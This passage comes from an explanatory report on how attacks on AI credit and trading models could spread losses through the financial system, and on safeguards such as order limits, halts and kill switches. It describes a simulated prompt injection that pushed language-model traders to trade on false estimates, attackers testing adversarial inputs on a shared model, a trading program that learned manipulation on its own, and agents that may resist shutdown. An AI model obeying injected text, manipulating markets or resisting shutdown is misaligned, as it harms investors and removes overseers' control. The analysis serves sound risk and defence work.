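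An applicant has no reason to make a model reject good borrowers, but a competitor or a saboteur with access to a data feed might. Rejecting one good borrower costs the example lender only its planned profit of $200, while a borrower who never repays costs it nearly $10,000. Rejecting 28% of good borrowers would cost the lender $5.6 million, and those borrowers would have to pay more elsewhere or go without a loan.

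If an attack makes a model refuse good borrowers, the lender might never discover the mistake, because it can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. Retraining would not help, since the new model would learn only from accepted borrowers. The lender could accept a small random sample of the people its model refuses and see how many repay, though it would lose money on those the model was right to refuse. There seems to be no public case of such an attack.

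### Provisions and capital

A bank sets aside provisions for the losses it expects and holds capital, its owners' money, against worse ones. A falsely low PD can reduce both. For the borrower with a true PD of 20%, a false PD of 4% leads the bank to provide for a loss of $240 instead of $1,200. If the bank uses its own PDs to set capital, the international Basel formula for this type of loan requires about $690 instead of $1,070.

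For all 1,000 loans, the capital shortfall is about $1.3 million, compared with the $93 million the bank holds against the whole portfolio. An attack would have to affect a far larger share of the loans to leave the bank dangerously short. Many banks, including most American ones, mainly use fixed risk weights set by regulators, so a false probability of default wouldn't change the capital they need. This shortfall is a calculation, and there seems to be no known case of an attacked model leaving a bank short of capital.

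### Selling the loans on

A lender can pass losses from mis-scored loans to investors by bundling the loans into securities. Junior investors usually take the first losses, and senior investors lose money only after the junior investors' stake is gone. Suppose junior investors absorb the first $50 million of losses on $1 billion of loans. In a downturn that doubles every borrower's probability of default and raises the loss on each defaulted loan to 75% of the amount owed, accurately scored loans would lose $60 million, and senior investors would bear $10 million of that. If a tenth of the borrowers actually had a 20% probability of default before the downturn, the loans would lose $84 million and senior investors would bear $34 million.

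American mortgages from before the 2008 financial crisis provide the best evidence that false loan data harm investors. In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*, Mian and Sufi (2015) compared the incomes on home buyers' applications with tax records for the same postcodes. In two poor areas of Chicago, applicants' stated incomes grew by 7.7% a year between 2002 and 2005, while residents' taxed incomes grew by 1.9%. The economists Adelino, Schoar and Severino thought the gap arose because richer people were moving in. Mian and Sufi reply that across the country, newcomers to such areas had no better credit scores than existing residents, and that incomes there later did badly. This favours fraud as the explanation, but postcode averages can't show which applicants lied.

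Loan-level data give more direct evidence. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, matched what sellers told investors about each mortgage with a credit bureau's records. About one loan in ten was falsely reported as owner-occupied or had an undisclosed second mortgage on the property. Default rates on these loans were more than 60% higher than on similar loans. The borrowers paid slightly more interest, but not enough to cover the risk, and securities with more misreported loans did not seem to pay investors more. Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, also counted inflated property valuations and found at least one sign of misreporting in about 48% of loans.

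In records from one large lender, Piskorski and colleagues found that the lender knew about second mortgages that investors were not told about. A model making the lender's decisions could therefore have had the right data while investors' models had the wrong data. An attacker who alters the file sent to investors doesn't need to fool the lender.

In *Liar's Loans, Mortgage Fraud, and the Great Recession*, Herndon (2017) estimates that foreclosures cost investors in these securities about $500 billion between 2007 and 2012. About $345 billion of that came from loans with little or no proof of income. Herndon attributes $125 billion of the $345 billion to fraud, because these loans lost more than fully documented ones with the same recorded risk. Some of those extra losses may instead have come from honest borrowers with unsteady incomes.

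Researchers disagree about whether the false data fooled investors. The Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation or a Failure in Due Diligence* (2013) argues that investors distrusted the data and forecast default rates accurately, so misreporting hasn't been shown to have caused their large losses. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2021) concludes from prices that buyers of the safest-rated securities were unaware of the fraud. Both could be partly right if investors allowed for some misreporting on average but couldn't tell which securities had the most.

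The false data may also have lowered the value of the property that secured the loans. In California postcodes where more than 15% of loans were fraudulent, house prices fell by an average of 44.6% between 2007 and 2010, compared with 5.4% where the share was below 3%, according to the American Economic Association. Easy credit and speculation could explain part of this difference.

### Tricolor

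Tricolor, an American company that sold cars on credit to people with poor or no credit records, is a more recent case. It funded its loans with short-term bank borrowing, then bundled many of them for investors (The Reynolds Center, *No credit, no problem*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that from about 2018 its executives pledged the same loans to several lenders and altered data so that nearly worthless loans met the lenders' rules. They say that by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*). The indictment also describes fake records of customers' payments (Bloomberg, *Tricolor Founder Chu Charged With Alleged Fraud, DOJ Says*).

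The alleged fraud had lasted about seven years when lenders questioned the data in the summer of 2025. Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on 10 September, owing its largest lenders more than $900 million. JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third were among the banks that lost money, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026). Three executives have pleaded guilty, but the founder, Daniel Chu, pleaded not guilty in June 2026.

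The allegations, if true, show that false loan data can mislead large banks for years. But the executives controlled the records, so they did not need adversarial examples. In a recorded call, Chu worried that an auditor might ask to see a loan on the company's screen. That basic check might have exposed the alleged fraud much earlier, whatever model the lenders used.

### Many lenders at once, and less credit afterwards

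False applications can reach several lenders at once. In *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders*, Australia's financial-crime agency, AUSTRAC, reported in August 2026 that it had found the same warning signs of mortgage fraud at ten banks. Applicants had inflated their incomes, misstated their jobs and invented business activity. According to The Business Times' *Australian regulator finds mortgage fraud across major banks*, some made their payments with money from abroad, which would have kept the loans from looking bad. Commonwealth Bank noticed the irregularities first and shared what it knew, according to AUSTRAC's *CEO speech AFIA Risk Summit*.

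Forged documents can fool several banks whether or not they buy the same credit score, so the case isn't evidence that a shared model failed. If lenders did share a score or a vendor, a falsification that fooled one might fool them all, but that is conjecture for now.

Once a lender discovers the error, it may have to cut lending. Suppose the example lender must keep capital equal to 10% of its loans and has exactly $100 million. If 5% of its borrowers never repay, the extra loss is $48.8 million. Profit covers $20 million of this, and the rest reduces capital to $71.2 million, which supports only $712 million of loans. The lender has to raise new capital or shrink its loan book by nearly 30%. It may also refuse more applicants because it no longer trusts its model.

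Tricolor stopped lending when it could no longer borrow, so there is evidence for this link at one firm. Credit also shrank across the economy after 2008, but false loan data can't be blamed alone because house prices were falling and there was a general panic.

### How large an attack would have to be

American banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had $14.2 trillion of loans in September 2026. They earned $84.8 billion that quarter and wrote off $19.2 billion of debt after recoveries, according to Shah, in *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*. The table estimates how many mis-scored loans would do serious damage, using four times these quarterly figures and assuming the same losses per dollar as in the example portfolio.

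| Damage to American banks | Extra loss | Loans needed if the true PD is 20%, not 4% | Loans needed if borrowers never repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-offs double for a year | $77 billion | $800 billion (5.6% of all loans) | $79 billion (0.6%) |
| A year's profit disappears | $339 billion | $3.5 trillion (25%) | $348 billion (2.4%) |

Mortgage lenders can sell the house after a default, so an attack on mortgages would probably have to be even larger. The $900 million that Tricolor owed its largest lenders was about one day's profit for those banks. The highest media estimate for the Australian fraud is A$4 billion of home purchases, according to AML Intelligence (2026), or 0.16% of the country's A$2.5 trillion home-loan market. Herndon's $125 billion is roughly the size needed, but it took years of false data from many lenders and brokers, many of whom profited from ignoring the problem.

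A single lender could fail much sooner. The example lender would use up its profit and capital if about 12% of its borrowers never repaid, or only $123 million of loans. Losses could also harm the financial system before they reached the totals in the table if they fell on firms that had borrowed heavily. Herndon points out that mortgage losses brought down firms such as Bear Stearns, which held both mortgage securities and complex bets on them. An attack on credit models could spread in the same way if investors knew that some loans were false but not which firms held them, though no attack has yet tested this.

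## How shared models, data and suppliers make firms fail together

Suppose an attacker publishes a false report that reaches 100 trading models, each at a different firm. The report has a 10% chance of misleading each model, and a misled model sells $1 million of shares. On average, ten models sell a total of $10 million. That average is the same whether the models are identical or completely different, but identical models would all be misled together, so there is a 10% chance that they sell $100 million at once.

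Suppose an attack has a one in ten chance of making each of 100 trading models sell $1 million of an asset, and that $50 million of sales would drive buyers away and set off margin calls. If the models make mistakes independently, the chance that 30 or more of them sell is about one in 40 million, so sales would almost never reach $50 million. If the models are identical, all 100 sell in one attack out of ten, and the $100 million total exceeds that level.

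Most real models fall somewhere in between. Their correlation, ρ, measures how closely their mistakes go together, from 0 for independent models to 1 for identical ones. If the sales of each of N models have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of s, then

variance of total sales = N × s² × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The square root of this is the typical distance between total sales and their average. In the example, s is $0.3 million.

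| Correlation | Typical distance from the $10 million average | Number of independent models with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | $9.9 million | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | $21.3 million | 2.0 |
| 1 | $30.0 million | 1 |

In the last column, the independent models split the same total trading equally. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 models are as risky as two independent ones, and a million models would be no safer.

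The calculation understates the danger from an attacker who can practise. If all 100 models are identical, the attacker can test false reports on a single copy until one works, which raises the chance of success against all of them from 10% towards 100%. The attacker may have to find 100 separate weaknesses if the models are all different. If they are only similar, success depends on how well an attack developed on one model transfers to the others.

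Firms can be similar in several ways, and each helps a different attack.

| What firms share | Attack it amplifies | Would different models help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data or news | False reports, altered prices, corrupted credit records | Not much, because the false data still reach every model |
| An underlying model | Adversarial examples and prompt injections tested on one copy | Yes, unless the other models have the same weakness |
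| Training goals or risk rules | A small price fall that triggers everyone's sales | Only if they have different goals or rules |
| A cloud or software supplier | A break-in, a corrupted update or an outage | Only if they run on another supplier's systems |

### The same news

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for one stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random. The rest used the same language model, and each saw an estimate of the stock's value. With neutral market commentary, the price stayed closer to the true value than with random traders alone. Similar models can therefore stabilise a market when their information is right.

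The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. A model using the 25% figure to correct a $120 estimate would value the stock at $96, and so would sell at $100 when it should buy. When the models did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the true value 42% of the time, compared with 100% under neutral commentary.

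The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the attack was partly a prompt injection. An outside attacker would struggle to reach every trader in every round with no honest reports in between. The test is good evidence that shared false news can make helpful traders harmful, but it is a poor guide to how large the error would be in a real market.

### The same model

Ross and colleagues also gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trade that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. The models shared about half of the remaining variance, and adding more models would not average that half away. More capable models were more alike. When the researchers controlled for capability, two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies, which suggests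 that changing supplier may not give a firm a very different model.

The size of this overlap is uncertain. The scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, and the researchers did not remove the effects of these on the models' answers. Two good models may match only because both respond sensibly to the same trend, and weaker models may match less because their answers are more random. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

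Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that language models in a simulated stock market followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Traders who use the same instructions could therefore act alike. Lopez-Lira also warns that agents built on similar models "might exhibit correlated responses" that amplify instability, though he did not measure this. *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading* quotes him making a stronger claim, that strategies from language models show "very strange, correlated trading behaviour".

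*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models ended a trading experiment with more similar amounts of money than people did. This doesn't show that the models traded at the same moments. Prices in the models' markets stayed near the stock's true value, so traders had little chance to gain or lose much.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage many clients' savings. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. With that market share and the overlap measured by Ross and colleagues, the agents' opinions varied as if there were 2.0 independent investors. Even perfect diversity among providers would raise this only to 3.5. Both figures assume that 40% of the variation in the agents' opinions comes from clients' own circumstances. If 80% did, the 2.0 would rise to about 6.

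Kohli also fed false information to only the agents served by one provider. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, regardless of the number of providers. Using several providers therefore limited the damage from one compromised model but did not protect against false information that reached them all.

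Without an attack, having fewer providers did not increase market-wide selling. The agents' opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, so a shared opinion crowded clients into particular stocks without pushing down the whole market. Most of the market-wide selling came from automatic rules, such as selling when prices became more volatile or when a client's losses passed a limit.

### The same goals and rules

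Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested whether AI investors would all withdraw from a mutual fund at once. A fund with very strong investments can survive even if everyone leaves. If the investments are middling, each investor should do whatever the others do.

Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. They all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids even cold stoves. Suppose staying pays $1.50 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.35, while leaving always pays $1. An agent that gets nothing in two of its first five tries at staying averages only $0.90. It switches to leaving and seldom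 tries staying again, so it doesn't learn that its estimate was too low. The agents learned separately, but they all made the same mistake because they shared a method and a goal.

In the experiment, language models never withdrew from a strong fund. With a middling fund, some withdrew and others stayed, although the models and their instructions were identical. The right choice depended on what the others would do, which the instructions didn't specify. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their choices converged. A false report might also make their choices converge by giving them all a reason to leave, but the experiment did not test this.

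Using the same model therefore doesn't guarantee identical decisions. When there was no attack, Wang and Saxena's agent did repeat its decisions exactly, but its instructions were to follow price trends, so it didn't have to guess what other agents would do.

Losses in August 2007 at quantitative funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, are the best-known case of similar strategies failing together without an attacker. Many of these funds owned the same shares and had bet against the same others. Kohli cites a study by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who found that the funds cut their positions together. Khandani and Lo thought one large fund had probably started it by selling quickly to raise cash. Its sales lowered the prices of the shares it owned, and it raised the prices of the shares it had bet against by buying them back. Other funds with the same positions lost on both sides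 and had to sell too. The losses began on 7 August, but a broad index did not show them, as the S&P 500 rose that day. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week.

An attacker who misled one firm's model could set off the same chain of selling if the firm was large enough. The other funds would suffer real losses and their own risk rules would make them sell, so the attacker would not have to deceive them.

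Kohli's replay of past crashes suggests that such rules matter most when prices fall fast. In the replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the 2008 fall, because they sold early and started buying back before prices reached their lowest point.

### The same supplier

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, and staff had to repair each one by hand. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors financial stability in the EU, cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026). The outage was an accident, but an intruder who controlled such an update could cause the same disruption on purpose.

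Subtle tampering with a credit-scoring vendor's model could be worse for lenders than an outage. If the vendor's servers fail, its customers notice at once and can stop lending or decide by hand. But they would all keep lending at the wrong price if an intruder changed the model so that it halved every estimated probability of default. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a corrupt data update could make many institutions fail at once, and that ordinary stress tests, which trace what banks owe each other, don't capture this risk well. They report that four companies have more than half of the market for financial risk-management software.

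The ESRB says recent AI models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them, which cuts the time firms have to respond from weeks to hours. Attackers can also work out from a supplier's patch where the flaw was, then attack firms that haven't installed the patch yet. A trading firm can install the patch immediately and risk a faulty installation like the one behind Knight Capital's losses, or test it first and stay exposed in the meantime.

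*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), argues that the main danger comes from one flaw exposing many institutions within a short time, more than from any new technique. Two lenders that buy credit scores from different vendors can still be vulnerable together if both vendors use the same cloud company or the same open-source code. EU financial firms keep registers of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these may miss the suppliers' own suppliers.

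Both reports deal mainly with attacks on software, and neither estimates the losses from a compromised trading or credit model. Adrian and colleagues cite recent outages at the payment systems of the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, which were technical faults. These outages show that a failure at one supplier can affect core markets, but not how likely an attacker is to cause such a failure.

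### What officials worry about

Cecchetti and colleagues list 11 features of AI that could increase systemic risk. Their ranking reflects how many sources of systemic risk each feature affects. The small number of suppliers ranks second, the similarity of models third and malicious use seventh. Cecchetti and colleagues say the ranking doesn't measure how severe the effects would be, so it is weak evidence that attacks are less dangerous than concentrated suppliers or similar models.

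According to Adrian and colleagues, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named four AI-related vulnerabilities in November 2024: dependence on suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risk, and poor models or data governance. The Bank of England runs a consortium with industry and the Financial Conduct Authority that studies supplier concentration and whether AI could spread market shocks faster. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee is concerned that market concentration could make AI trading more correlated, according to Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026).

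In a speech on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that AI models could produce herd-like trading, that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, and that attackers could exploit software flaws, according to CNA. The Fed had just reported that 87% of the contacts it surveyed saw AI as a major risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence of concern about firms using similar models, because the contacts' worries included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in AI profits.

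These officials mostly discuss herding as an accident and attacks as break-ins. They pay much less attention to the possibility that someone could deliberately feed the same false input to many similar models. Adrian and colleagues come close to this scenario when they warn that coordinated disinformation could increase herding in a market already under stress. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that criminals could use AI to persuade investors to take a position and then bet against them. Neither group estimates how likely these attacks are.

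### Reasons to expect less herding

Trading firms have good reason to use different strategies, because firms that use the same one split its profit. When a misled model sells an asset too cheaply, a firm with a different strategy can buy it and limit the price fall.

Language models may also copy other traders less than people do. Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, used language models to repeat an experiment first run with finance professionals. Each trader could see earlier trades and received a private signal about an asset's value that was right 70% of the time. In a version where following the crowd, or herding, could be profitable, the professionals traded on their own signal in 51% of decisions and herded in 6%. Four language models traded on their own signal in 97% of decisions on average and never herded. When the researchers guided the models to maximise profit, the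 models herded in 47% of decisions.

This is only partly reassuring. The models seldom herded because they usually ignored other people's trades, even when those trades contained useful information. This shared mistake didn't harm the market because their signals differed. If they all received the same false signal, it would make them trade in the same direction.

The models also shared a weakness. They followed their signals in 99% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad, but in only 51% when the colours were swapped. Firms that use similar models could all miss such a flaw if they test only on familiar inputs.

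Variety doesn't always reduce selling, either. In one version of Kohli's simulation, where agents traded on strong opinions, bad weeks were worse when those opinions were independent than when all came from one provider. The difference largely disappeared under a different assumption about price impact, so it may not appear in real markets.

Nobody seems to have measured how similar real firms' trading models are, and secrecy doesn't guarantee that the models differ. The funds that lost money in August 2007 kept their strategies secret but still held many of the same positions. Secrecy also made it hard for each fund to know how many others would have to sell the same shares.

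## Safeguards in firms, markets and law

A firm can stop a misled model's order before it reaches an exchange. If the order gets through, the exchange can pause trading, and regulators can later punish whoever was responsible. Attackers use different methods, so a safeguard that stops one attack may not stop another.

### Protecting and testing the model

Change control prevents people from altering a model after the firm has approved it. Once two people have signed off a version, software calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's parameters. The trading system recalculates the fingerprint every morning and trades only if it matches the original. This would catch changes like those Jian Wu allegedly made at Two Sigma. It would miss a developer who corrupts a model before approval, and it can't detect false news or misleading orders, which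 don't change the parameters. Change control also delays legitimate repairs.

Independent validation can catch some problems before a model is approved. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance recommends "effective challenge", a critical review of the model by experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. They normally do this before the bank first uses the model, and the bank then keeps comparing the model's predictions with what happens. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

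These checks are better at finding a badly built model than one under attack. A comparison with outcomes would expose the mis-scored loans in the earlier example only after about ten months. The guidance's passages on testing, validation and monitoring don't mention adversarial attacks. They tell banks to consider weaknesses that several of their own models share because they use the same data or methods, but they don't cover weaknesses shared across banks.

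The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that trades on news, and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for those systems. It does cover a tree ensemble that scores loans. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. British regulators took a broader approach in 2023 with principles that apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC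 inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

A firm can add adversarial testing, in which its own staff or hired specialists attack the model before release. The test has to resemble a real attack, because the credit model that withstood a standard attack by Simonetto and colleagues failed against a more realistic one. Even if a well-designed test finds no weakness, other attackers might. The firm also has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

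### Limits on orders

A limit written in ordinary code works even if nobody knows why the model is wrong. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires American brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer's trading agent can't switch them off.

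Knight Capital became the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, paying $12 million. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop trading. The account ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion.

A limit can also block only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The other $189 billion went to a program that would have sold the shares over the day, and the program had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

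Limits on single orders don't stop an attack that makes many accounts each place an ordinary one. A $16,000 purchase looks harmless, but 100,000 of them add up to $1.6 billion. A broker could cap its agents' combined orders in one stock at, say, 5% of normal daily volume, which would be $500 million for the large stock in the earlier example. But the cap would also stop agents from acting on true news, and it would not count orders from agents at other brokers.

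European law already requires trading firms to limit the value, volume and price of algorithmic orders. In February 2026, ESMA published a briefing to make national supervisors apply these rules more consistently. It covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing, outsourcing and, more briefly, AI. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets even one parameter of an order, such as its size, even if a person is also involved, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. The rules therefore still apply to an AI agent's orders when an employee approves them.

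Firms also stay responsible for systems they outsource, and they should stress-test and document important strategy changes, according to RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Although the underlying limits are binding, CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is not, and that firms don't have to explain why they depart from it.

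### Shutting down one firm's trading

EU trading firms must also be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Such a switch would have helped Knight, which lost about $10 million a minute. Stopping after five minutes instead of 45 would have cut the loss to roughly $50 million, if losses built up evenly. But somebody has to decide to use the switch, and Knight's staff didn't act on the 97 emails its systems sent them about the fault before the market opened. During the crisis, staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

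After a shutdown, a firm still holds its existing positions. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of shares and plans to sell $10 million of index futures to protect itself against a fall in the market. If its trading system shuts down between the two trades and the market falls by 2%, the fund loses about $200,000. A firm therefore needs someone who can complete or reverse unfinished trades by hand. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could also provoke shutdowns.

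### When exchanges stop trading

Exchanges can interrupt a fall in prices after orders caused by an attack have reached the market. The table shows the main American triggers in normal trading hours for stocks priced above $3.

| What stops | Trigger | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of a large company | Price stuck 5% above or below its average over the past five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Shares of most smaller companies | The same, but at 10% | 5 minutes |
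| All shares | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| All shares | S&P 500 falls 13% | 15 minutes |
| All shares | S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |

If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody may trade them below $95 or above $105. If sellers are still offering shares at $95 after 15 seconds, trading pauses. The 5% limit doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day, and the 7% and 13% market-wide halts don't apply after 3:25 pm. Protection against a false report is therefore weakest near the close, when prices matter most for valuing funds.

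These halts would respond to an attack that moves prices suddenly and sharply but would miss slower or smaller ones. The 400 misled agents in the simulation lowered a stock's price by 9.6%, which would have triggered a pause. The Associated Press hoax moved the S&P 500 by less than 1%, far too little to trigger a market-wide halt. A gradual fall can also avoid a pause because the five-minute average falls with the price. The average lags the price by about two and a half minutes, so a stock falling steadily by 1.5% a minute stays only about 3.7% below it and could lose 14% in ten minutes without a pause.

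A halt helps most if someone can disprove the false report before trading restarts. After a fake press release about Emulex in 2000, Nasdaq halted trading in the shares for about three hours. The company denied the story, and the price recovered most of its fall, but people who had sold before the halt still lost money. A five-minute halt would give the White House enough time to deny an explosion, but it would not give an auditor enough time to check an accusation about a company's accounts. Agents still relying on the report would then keep selling when trading restarted.

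### Do halts calm trading?

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known example is from China, which in January 2016 introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. On 4 January, the fall reached 7% within minutes of the market reopening after the first halt. The same happened even faster on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the system that night.

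The American evidence is more reassuring. The 7% halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and investment firms found no significant magnet effect. On 16 March the S&P 500 closed down 12%, just short of the 13% trigger. The group's members had a stake in the system, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts. Still, China's two triggers were only two percentage points apart, which gave traders much more reason to rush to sell after the first halt.

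Limits on single stocks have had mixed effects. David Cho and colleagues studied Taiwan, where a stock's price could move by no more than 7% a day. They found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices fell faster near the lower one. When American markets fell sharply on 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. Traders who normally buy a fund when it becomes cheaper than the shares it holds struggled to do so when either the fund or those shares weren't trading. None of this evidence comes from markets where AI agents do much of the trading. Agents can also read the public triggers, so they might all try to sell just before the price falls to one.

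### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices, but they judge the price, not the reason for the trade. In normal hours they generally let a trade stand if its price was within the limits described above. Someone whose agent acted on a false report and sold at 4% below the recent average would get nothing back.

After Knight's failure, the exchanges cancelled only trades made at least 30% away from the opening price, and these were in just six of the 154 stocks affected. Cancelling more trades would return more money to victims, but it would also make buying during a sudden fall riskier, as the 2010 cancellations did.

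### The Bank of England's off-switch

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that the Bank is exploring whether markets need a safeguard that could restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash (Breeden, 2026). She compared it to circuit breakers and kill switches, and presented it as a question for research. She also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

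CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* interpreted the speech as a possible shift towards rules written for AI. But in September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote that "credible points of intervention" had to come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, described this as a call for a kill switch, but the Bank has not published a design for one.

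Exchanges can already halt trading for everyone. A switch that stops only AI agents would be new, and it would require someone to identify them. EU firms must record which algorithm made a trading decision, but the record doesn't distinguish a language model from a simple formula. The switch would also need a rule about which levels of autonomy it covers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 46% of responding firms used agents that can act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey counted uses of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many of the agents trade.

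There may also be no single machine to switch off. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, notes that agents can run on several cloud services in several countries and may resist being shut down. Brokers or exchanges can block an agent's orders without shutting it down, but only in markets that take part.

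Stopping the agents could also make a fall worse. Suppose investors want to sell $100 million of a stock and buy $80 million within ten minutes, and agents account for $30 million of the selling and $40 million of the buying. Without the agents, $70 million of sales face only $40 million of purchases, so the gap grows from $20 million to $30 million. The effect of switching them off therefore depends on whether they are mostly buying or selling at the time. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that agents could themselves threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

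Someone must also have authority to use the switch on incomplete information, and the law must settle who pays if using it was a mistake. The switch would be a target, because anyone who took control of it could stop part of the market. It would probably work better against an obvious malfunction than against a well-made false report, because officials might not know for hours whether the agents responding to the report were wrong.

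### Why halts don't stop loan losses

Trading halts don't help a lender that has already lent to borrowers who won't repay. Pausing trade in securities backed by those loans might delay a fall in the securities' price, but it doesn't change how much the borrowers owe or can afford to repay.

A lender can stop making new loans, but this may cost more than the attack. The example lender makes about 8,300 loans a month and plans to earn $200 on each, so a one-month freeze would cost it nearly $1.7 million. The 1,000 borrowers with a true PD of 20% add only $0.96 million of losses in a year. If they all came through one broker who also sent 1,000 honest applicants, the lender could stop accepting applications from that broker alone. Each month, it would give up about $17,000 of profit on the honest borrowers and avoid losing about $63,000 on the others. To do this in time, the lender needs to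 check applications and compare groups of loans early, and it needs capital to absorb the losses those checks miss.

### Market-abuse law

The law works mainly by deterring attackers, which it can do only if investigators can identify them and prove an offence. Under the American ban on spoofing, prosecutors must show that a trader meant to cancel an order when placing it. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the ban, after a jury heard a programmer testify that Coscia had asked for orders that worked like a decoy.

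An attacker who computes orders to fool a model might leave even better evidence of intent, because software that searches for the orders most likely to make someone else's forecast wrong has few innocent uses. Intent is harder to establish when a trading program learns manipulation on its own, as the one trained by Coletta and colleagues did in simulation, because its owner may have told it only to make money.

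The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. It prohibits orders that are likely to give false signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. It also prohibits spreading information that the person knew, or should have known, was false. Criminal convictions still usually require proof of intent. Neither approach does much against attackers whom the authorities can't identify or arrest.

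### The AI Act and DORA

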